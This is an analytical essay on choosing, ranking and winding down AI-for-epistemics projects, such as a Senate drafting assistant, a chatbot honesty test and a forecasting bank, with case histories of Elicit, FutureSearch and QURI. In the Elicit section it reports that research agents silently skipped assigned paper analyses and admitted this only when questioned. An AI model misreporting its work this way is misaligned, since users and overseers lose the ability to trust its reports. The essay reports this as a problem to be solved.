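| | Senate assistant | Chatbot test | Biosecurity bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score counts | Drafts that lawyers accept without changes of substance | Verdicts that match specialists' | Questions resolved correctly |
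| Plain-model baseline | 60% | 80% | 94% |
| Project's score | 72% | 90% | 98% |
| Baseline's yearly gain | 10 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Pass-through | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Time until the lead closes | 29 months | 60 months | 32 months |
| Expected window | 6 months | 14.4 months | 24 months |
| Independence needed | Freedom to replace the model | Funding, judges, publication | No early access for a developer |
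| Asset | Lawyers' corrections, if the Senate lets the team keep them | Verified answers and a dated series of results | Specialists' forecasts made before the event |
| Payer | Senate offices | Foundation without shares in AI companies | Health agency or foundation |

The bank's pass-through is low because a score of 98% leaves little room to improve. In all three cases the lead would outlast the window, so a rival or a change in the rules would end the project's contribution before general models caught up. A team that measured only its lead would think the assistant could contribute for more than two years.

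### Benefit and ranking

The expected benefit is the window times the number of decisions affected per month times the benefit per decision. For the assistant, a decision is one draft or briefing. For the test, it is an organisation's choice of chatbot, and for the bank, it is an agency's choice of how much to trust a forecast.

| | Window (months) | Decisions per month | Benefit per decision | Total benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
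|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate assistant | 6 | 400 | $300 | $720,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Chatbot test | 14.4 | 40 | $2,000 | $1,152,000 | $500,000 | $652,000 |
| Biosecurity bank | 24 | 4 | $10,000 | $960,000 | $500,000 | $460,000 |

The test comes first, but not securely. Halving or doubling any one of a project's three inputs halves or doubles its total benefit, while the cost stays the same:

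| One input changes | Project's new net benefit | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, halved | −$240,000 | Test, bank, assistant |
| Assistant, doubled | $840,000 | Assistant, test, bank |
| Test, halved | $76,000 | Bank, assistant, test |
| Test, doubled | $1,804,000 | Test, bank, assistant |
| Bank, halved | −$20,000 | Test, assistant, bank |
| Bank, doubled | $1,420,000 | Bank, test, assistant |

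Changing a single input can put any of the three projects first, and nobody could estimate these inputs to within a factor of two by desk research alone. The team should therefore spend its first weeks on whichever uncertain input is easiest to check. For the test, it could show sample results to twenty people who buy chatbots for hospitals or schools and ask which contracts they would have changed.

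The range of half to double also misses the chance that a benefit is negative. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, relaying a Politico report, lawyers in the House office that drafts legislation spend longer repairing AI-written bills than writing them from scratch would take. Some drafts define "state" as the fifty states, which would exclude Washington, D.C. and tribal nations from federal programmes. These accounts are mostly anonymous and include no time records. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* notes that Politico also found no entirely AI-written bill that had been voted on in either chamber.

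Any estimate of the assistant's benefit has to subtract the lawyers' time. If each draft saves an aide three hours at $60 an hour but takes a lawyer two hours at $100 an hour, it loses $20. Over 2,400 drafts, the assistant would lose $48,000, not counting the team's own costs.

The assistant might do better if it served the lawyers instead, because their workload is growing. Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying': AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress* reports that requests to the House office were 72% higher in 2025 than two years earlier. Charlotte Lee, who helped design one of the office's tools, told Politico that the lawyers can't use commercial AI, although members and interest groups can. A team would have to find out why before building anything, because the same reason might rule out its tool.

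### Why points don't work

It is tempting to give each project up to two points per heuristic and add them up:

| | Small high-stakes group | Independence | Data and track record | Low revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate assistant | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Chatbot test | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Biosecurity bank | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The bank scores highest, but it may not find anyone to pay for it. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund has closed, and EA Funds says that for now its Transformative AI Fund will back biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. If the team has a 40% chance of finding a payer and spends nothing otherwise, the bank's expected net benefit falls from $460,000 to $184,000. Its score would stay at six points even if the chance were zero.

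Adding up a project's scores on the four heuristics lets its strengths offset a weakness they can't fix. A project with good data still fails if it can't pay its staff, and an assistant for senators is useless if the sergeant at arms doesn't allow it. Before scoring the projects, a team should look for any single fact about each one that would reduce its benefit to nothing.

The same fact can also earn points under two heuristics. The chatbot test gets two points for independence and two for low revenue, largely because its most obvious customers, the developers, are the companies it tests. If a law made developers buy such tests, their fees would make the work profitable, attract large audit firms and make the test depend on developers' money, so it would lose four of its five points. The bank similarly gets points for a small group of users and for low revenue, both because there are few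 biosecurity officials.

The heuristics are useful mainly as reminders to check particular estimates. If users will accept an answer only from an independent source, a developer's free version doesn't make the project redundant. Low revenue may keep rivals away for longer, but it also makes it harder to find someone to pay for the project. Serving a small group that makes high-stakes decisions raises the benefit per decision but lowers the number of decisions, so it increases the total benefit only if the first effect is larger.

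### Conflicts between the heuristics

The team running the chatbot test has to choose between independence and access when it decides what to measure. Finnveden's list of what an evaluator might report includes the share of a chatbot's statements that are clearly false and how often it contradicts itself with different audiences. Anyone with an account can measure these. The list also includes lie-detection tests on the AI. Tests that read a model's internal workings need the developer's cooperation unless the model's weights are public. The team could start with the measures that need no permission, then publish any work that depends on a developer as a separate report with its own terms.

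Finnveden also proposed testing whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking to a chatbot about related subjects. The test requires volunteers but no special access to the model, so an outsider can run it as well as the developer. It also measures what matters most to users, because a chatbot can mislead them by leaving things out even if everything it says is true.

Low revenue can conflict with survival because some funders favor projects that earn little. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI, is very unlikely to support projects that have significant commercial value or that companies could be expected to build. If the chatbot test's team sold private reports to hospitals to get through a year when money was short, the project might become less attractive to such funders. A team can ask its funders beforehand how much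 sales income they would accept.

The bank faces a similar conflict because the funds still open to it are mostly interested in AI. It could devote half of its questions to AI and biology, including some about when a developer will restrict a model because of its biological abilities. That would improve its chances with those funds but leave fewer questions about ordinary outbreaks, which health agencies probably need more.

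A small group of users may also make too few decisions to show whether a tool works. To detect the assistant's 12-point lead with 80% power, a team needs about 196 requests if the lead has a standard deviation of 0.6 across requests, since (2.8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.12)² = 196. A committee with 20 suitable requests a year would take almost ten years to supply them, but the assistant's window is six months. The team would have to test the assistant on old public bills or pool requests from several committees.

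The number of outbreaks limits the bank in a similar way. Suppose it asks five questions about each of 24 outbreaks a year, and forecasting errors on the same outbreak have a correlation of 0.3. The year's 120 questions are then equivalent to 120 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 55, independent ones, so two years give about 109. If the true chance of each event is 70%, it takes about 84 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 50%, and about 340 to distinguish 70% from 60%. Within its window, the bank could therefore identify poor forecasters but not rank the good ones. If agencies mainly want to choose among good forecasters, $10,000 per decision is too high.

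Users' need for secrecy makes it hard to build a public track record. A senator won't let a supplier publish the questions her office asked before a vote. Senator Moreno has described an AI staffer called Albert, but his office didn't answer when NPR asked what powers it and whether it complies with Senate rules. A health agency might refuse to reveal which outbreaks worried it.

A forecasting team can make its record partly checkable even when its forecasts are too sensitive to publish right away. When it makes a forecast, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the matter is no longer sensitive, it releases the file, and anyone can check it against the code. The team also has to state how many fingerprints it has published and how many files remain closed, because otherwise it could release only its successes. This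 method hardly works for drafting advice, because no later event shows whether the advice was good.

### Choosing a form other than a product

Better decisions don't always require a new tool. Forethought advises choosing a way to speed up an application by its likeliest bottleneck, the date by which the work has to pay off and the means available. One aim, fewer errors in bills that people draft with AI, could take five forms:

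| Form | What the team would make | When it beats building a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 300 drafting tasks that often go wrong, scored for each new model | Developers could fix the fault but don't know how common it is |
| Dataset | Flawed drafts paired with lawyers' corrections | Developers want to fix the fault but lack examples |
| Position inside a developer | Changes to how the company trains and tests its model | The fix needs the company's models, data or computing power |
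| Demonstration | A rough checker that the Senate's own staff could copy | An organisation with money and users doubts that the tool is possible |
| Product | A finished checker with support and updates | Nobody else will adapt and maintain it for these users |

Gizmodo quotes an anonymous congressional staffer's complaint that people outside Congress use Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislation. A benchmark could improve those drafts, but an assistant for Senate staff won't. Suppose a benchmark costs $80,000 and has a 10% chance of persuading a developer to fix the errors, which would add $50 of value to each of 10,000 drafts a month for six months. Its expected benefit is 0.1 × 6 × 10,000 × $50 = $300,000, or $220,000 after costs, against $120,000 for the assistant. The assistant does better if the chance is below about 7%.

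A model that scores well on 300 tasks may still draft a flawed bill. According to Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, evaluations have mainly served to measure scientific progress, and policymakers need to work with developers and researchers to define and interpret them more rigorously. The team should hold back some tasks that developers never see, so that it can tell whether a model's drafting skill extends beyond the tasks it was developed on.

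A dataset might cost somewhat more in total than the benchmark. If retired drafting lawyers take two hours to write each pair of drafts and charge $100 an hour, 500 pairs cost $100,000. Writing new examples avoids releasing members' confidential drafts. A team that has money but no lawyers could offer a prize instead. Forethought suggests that where good data are the bottleneck, a prize for better benchmarks might be worth more than collecting the data directly.

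A job inside a developer is the best choice when the fault lies in the model. An engineer who gets a model to admit that it can't find the right section of a law helps everyone who uses that model. But the company can reassign her, and she couldn't run the chatbot test, because the tester must be independent of the company. Finnveden also suggested a middle course, in which an outside team asks a developer's staff what they need and tries to impress them with its work. If the team can no longer compete, people inside may want to start a similar project or give the team privileged access to the company's models.

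A demonstration can take very little time and money. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* describes an event that the funding platform held with Elicit, a maker of AI research tools. About 40 people took part, the organisers judged nine projects built in eight hours, and the prizes came to $10,000. Officials can also build their own tools. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes how Zachary Florman, a congresswoman's communications director, used a recess to build a bot that tracks action on the House floor in real time. If an aide can do that, a team should show its idea to a few aides before it hires anyone.

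A project can sometimes succeed by publishing a design for others to build. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes how AI systems could write context notes on misleading posts and how a browser could display them as people read. It judges that bots can already write notes that people find helpful on at least some kinds of misleading post. A browser company could build on the design, so Forethought would not need to attract users itself. But companies may ignore a published design, so whoever writes one should have a particular company in mind and ask what would persuade it to use the design.

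A product is still the best form when the tool has to fit one institution's documents and someone has to keep it working. One example is the House's Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error when it can't work out where a change belongs. The Clerk of the House reported to Congress that the Clerk's staff built the suite with the House's drafting lawyers and contractors, gave all House staff a basic edition, and gave selected Senate staff access to the suite. A team that wanted to improve drafting in the Senate could ask to join that work as a contractor before building a competing tool.

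## Deciding after launch whether to continue, hand over or stop

A team chooses a project based on estimates, and after launch it starts to learn how wrong they were. Todd's May 2024 post provides some real cases of efforts already under way: FutureSearch, Philip Tetlock's group, Danny Halawi's research, Ought and Elicit. Sage, a small charity, said in the comments that it was considering similar work.

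### What became of the projects named in 2024

Two of Todd's entries share an origin. Ought was a non-profit lab that built Elicit, an AI research assistant. In September 2023, eight months before Todd's post, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new company and that most of Ought's staff had moved there. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, but it kept shares in Elicit and may resume work if they pay out.

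Elicit has since rebuilt its product. When Todd wrote, it mainly searched for papers and summarised them. It then added systematic reviews that followed a fixed sequence of searching, screening, extracting data and writing. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, co-founder Jungwon Byun says that in March or April 2025 the company began to rebuild Elicit around agents that choose their own steps. Finnveden had expected forecasting systems to drop fixed sequences in the same way.

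Agents can skip work without saying so. Elicit's other founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, described asking research agents to analyse about 100 papers and then asking how many they had analysed. Some replied that they had not done what he asked. Elicit responded with a small programming language in which the agent writes a procedure, which the software then applies the same way to every document, even if there are 10,000. Stuhlmüller thought that Anthropic had recently launched a feature with similar properties, so Elicit may not keep this advantage for long. For quick questions, Byun sees Elicit as only matching other assistants.

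Academics and other individuals are still Elicit's largest group of users, but the money is moving to corporate customers. Elicit raised $22 million in February 2025 to expand beyond academia. Its *What's going on in AI?* (2026), taken from an update to investors, reports agreements with about 30% of the top 20 drug companies. Its best market so far is health economics, where companies estimate whether a drug is worth its price. Elicit explains that it can't start with problems that have little revenue potential. It also concedes that much of the health economics work is about persuading authorities that a drug is worthwhile, and suggests helping regulators too.

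Elicit also retests its tool against new general models. It wrote the 40 tasks in its *BioDecisionBench* from 26 cases of poor reasoning in the life sciences, and three AI judges scored the answers. Elicit's agent scored 76.6%, Claude Opus 5 68.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 66.3%. Three specialised science agents scored below both general models, at between 45% and 49%, although one of them ran on an older Claude model.

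Elicit's lead of 7.9 points depends on a single step, in which a second model criticises the first model's answer, using guidance on common reasoning errors, and the first model rewrites it. In preliminary tests without this step, Elicit had no lead. The developer of a general assistant could add a similar step. The guidance may also suit the test unusually well, since Elicit wrote both and the test collects reasoning errors. Elicit had not yet published the tasks when it reported the result, so outsiders could not check this.

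FutureSearch has also looked for paying users. The company says its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, was previously chief technology officer at Metaculus. It sells access to an AI forecaster, which Astral Codex Ten uses as its example of a frontier model inside a scaffold. In March 2026 it also offered an agent that researches each row of a spreadsheet, for example to find the annual price of each company's software, according to a copy of its product page on the Longterm Wiki. The Daily Workflow's *Futuresearch* (2026), a directory entry, lists a free plan and a paid one from about $29 a month. The company also has investors and trades with its own money.

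According to the jobs site Simplify, FutureSearch had 3,500 registered users in August 2026, 2,400 of whom had joined in the previous thirty days. Even if these second-hand figures are right, they can't show whether people keep using the tool.

Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters known, was president and chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute when Forethought published Finnveden's essay in 2024. The institute has turned towards measuring AI forecasters and collecting expert forecasts, so each new model gives it more to test. Its largest known backer is the funder behind the closed Forecasting Fund, which had recommended $10.08 million for the institute over three years.

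Halawi produced a research paper rather than a service. Other teams now train models directly on outcomes, which goes a step beyond his method. It is unclear what he has done with forecasting since.

Sage had already changed direction once. It had planned to pay a team to forecast questions for important research, but it struggled to write questions that events could settle, and good forecasters had little time. It made apps instead, including Fatebook, which records people's predictions. Open Philanthropy's *Sage Software Tools for Forecasting* records a $550,000 grant for this work. Sage also makes AI Digest, a site that explains and demonstrates what current models can do, including through interactive demos. In a funding appeal on Manifund, Sage said it was interested in building tools that use AI for epistemics, and that it would most likely fail because usage stalled.

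| Project | Main work by 2026 | Who pays | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Research agent for scientists and drug companies | Customers and investors | Moved to paying professionals |
| FutureSearch | Forecasting and web research | Subscribers and investors | Moved towards paying professionals |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Benchmarks, expert panels and risk forecasts | Mainly foundations | Moved towards data and evaluation |
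| Sage | Prediction apps and AI demonstrations | Grants and donations | Moved partly from tools to showing what models can do |
| Ought | Very little | Its remaining assets | Sold Elicit to a new company in 2023 and became nearly inactive |
| Halawi's research | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Only Elicit's founders clearly connect their product's redesign to better general models. The others may have changed for several reasons.

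Six cases cannot establish a success rate. Counting Ought and Elicit as one project leaves five, of which four are active. Even if the five were a random sample, that would be consistent with a true survival rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. They were not a random sample, because Todd named projects he had already noticed, and failed projects often disappear along with their websites. Being active also doesn't show that a project improves anyone's decisions.

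### The Longterm Wiki and its maker

The Longterm Wiki is a reference site on AI risk and related subjects, written largely with Claude. According to its own notice, it has not been actively maintained since May 2026. This section includes it because work on it stopped, so it can't be added to the five cases above.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which Ozzie Gooen founded in 2019, made the wiki. About seven years later, QURI announced that it would stop developing software and doing research, and only maintain its main tools. In the announcement, *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen gives his reasons for the institute as a whole but doesn't mention the wiki, so it is unclear why work on the wiki stopped.

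He gave three reasons in the institute's case: he had felt constrained by his computing budget, he had become more worried that powerful AI would arrive soon, and Google DeepMind had offered him an AI safety job where he expected to do more good. None of the three was that a general model had overtaken his tools.

Gooen described two other pressures in replies to readers. Funders had been hard to keep, as the FTX Future Fund and the Forecasting Fund had both closed fairly quickly. He was also unsure whether Squiggle, QURI's language for estimates that include uncertainty, offered enough to a large company now that general models were much more powerful.

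Gooen had considered running the tools as a business but decided against it, partly because the market was small and partly because he wanted to help non-profit researchers and suspected that selling to companies would get in the way. Elicit made the opposite choice. It now has far more money than QURI had but spends much of its effort on drug companies' problems. A team should decide before launch which outcome it prefers, because a loss of funding may force the choice within weeks.

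### Rules to set before launch

People who have spent two years on a tool will find reasons to give it another six months. A team can guard against this by writing down, before launch, which events will make it change course and what it will then do. The thresholds here are suggestions:

| Event | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer releases a major model | Retest within 30 days | Add no features until the team has published the new scores |
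| The lead falls below its noise | Two successive releases, at least two months apart | Stop work on the scaffold; keep the data or test if people use it, and otherwise hand over |
| Users return to a general assistant | Returning users fall by a third in a quarter, and most leavers name an assistant | Offer the useful part inside that assistant, or close the interface |
| A payer leaves | Signed income covers less than nine months | Cut costs at once, search for a new payer for 60 days, then start the handover |
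| The only maintainer leaves | No successor within 30 days | Stop development and post a dated notice |

The last rule comes from QURI, which had relied mainly on Gooen for a year. Under the other four rules, QURI's users would have had no warning that he was about to take another job.

A lead is below its noise if it is smaller than two standard errors. The rule requires two failures because a good tool can fail one test by chance. If the tool's true lead is three standard errors, its measured lead will fall below two about 16% of the time on one test, but only about 2.5% of the time on two tests in a row. A tool with no true lead will fail both tests about 95% of the time. These figures apply if the team uses fresh questions for each test.

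The rule works badly if the tests are too small. Suppose the true lead is 0.01 Brier points and the gap on each question has a standard deviation of 0.10. With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.01, so the tool will fail both tests about 71% of the time even though it is better than the plain model. It takes 900 questions for a lead of 0.01 to equal three standard errors. Before launch, the team should therefore choose the smallest lead that would justify keeping the tool, and make the tests large enough to detect it.

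A project that is no more accurate than general models may continue if its users need something other than accuracy. For example, a hospital may still want an independent checker that is only as accurate as the developer's own. The team should write down that reason in advance, name the users who have the need, and ask them at each retest whether they still have it, so that the team can't use independence as an excuse to ignore the scores.

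Registrations and page views don't show whether regular users are leaving. A team can instead count how many of the people who used the tool at least four times in one month did so again three months later. It should then ask ten of those who left to show how they last did the task they had used the tool for. If they opened Claude or ChatGPT, the team may still be able to offer something through that assistant. In July 2026, Elicit launched a connection that lets customers' own agents call its functions. A team whose data are its main advantage could do the same and stop maintaining a website.

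When a payer leaves, the team needs enough money to stop properly. Suppose a handover takes two people three months at $9,000 a month each, and servers and bookkeeping then cost $6,000 a year for four years. The total is $54,000 + $24,000 = $78,000, or about three months' spending for a project that costs $25,000 a month. The team should set this aside at the start, because few donors will pay to close something. QURI has committed funding for at least four years of basic maintenance, which is one reason people can keep using Guesstimate and Squiggle.

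### An orderly handover

A team that wants to hand over a project should first find out which parts others would want. When a reader offered to take over QURI, Gooen replied that there wasn't much to take over except Guesstimate and Squiggle. QURI had a simple brand and a small community, but few staff or other assets. A team should therefore offer its software, data and users separately, to whoever can use each. For example, the British trade department, which used Redbox, took over the part it needed when it decided to keep its own version.

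If the new owner is a company run by the project's own staff, someone else has to decide on the handover. Ought left the sale of Elicit to three directors with no conflict of interest. They took legal advice and used an independent valuation, and Ought received a stake in the new company that could pay for later work.

Donors should also be able to see what assets left the charity. In the year of the sale, Ought's net assets fell from $5.7 million to $2.0 million, according to ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, although its recorded loss was only $250,000. There may be a simple explanation for the other $3.5 million, but it isn't in those summary figures. A one-page account of each transfer would settle the question.

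The team should then publish its data and tests, with instructions that a stranger can follow. Ought left useful material behind, including open-source software for tracing what a language-model program does. But Ought's page still lists Elicit as one of its projects and invites job applications. On Hugging Face, Ought's datasets are still public, but its leaderboard shows only an error message. A plain, dated table of the final scores would have needed no upkeep.

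A team should not publish every test question, because developers may train new models on them. It can publish most and give the rest to another evaluator. It also has to remove users' private information and check that it has the right to release any licensed material.

Users need notice, perhaps ninety days, and a way to download their records in a common format. The team should ask them before passing their details to a new owner. It should also tell them what the last retest found, even if the best replacement is a general model they already have. Two of QURI's services, Foretold and Metaforecast, had not worked for some time before QURI took steps to close them formally, and users should not have to learn of a closure that way.

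The scored forecasts are the part that nobody can recreate, so they should stay available after the website closes. The team should save each forecast with its outcome, its score and the details recorded with it. Plain files are best, with one copy in a public archive that the team doesn't run. The team must keep the misses and the forecasts from versions it later replaced.

Some questions will still be open when the project closes. The team should name a person or institution to resolve them and, if the last one runs until 2030, set aside a small fee for the work. If the team published only cryptographic fingerprints of sensitive forecasts, it has to leave the original files with someone who can release them later, since nobody can recover a forecast from its fingerprint.
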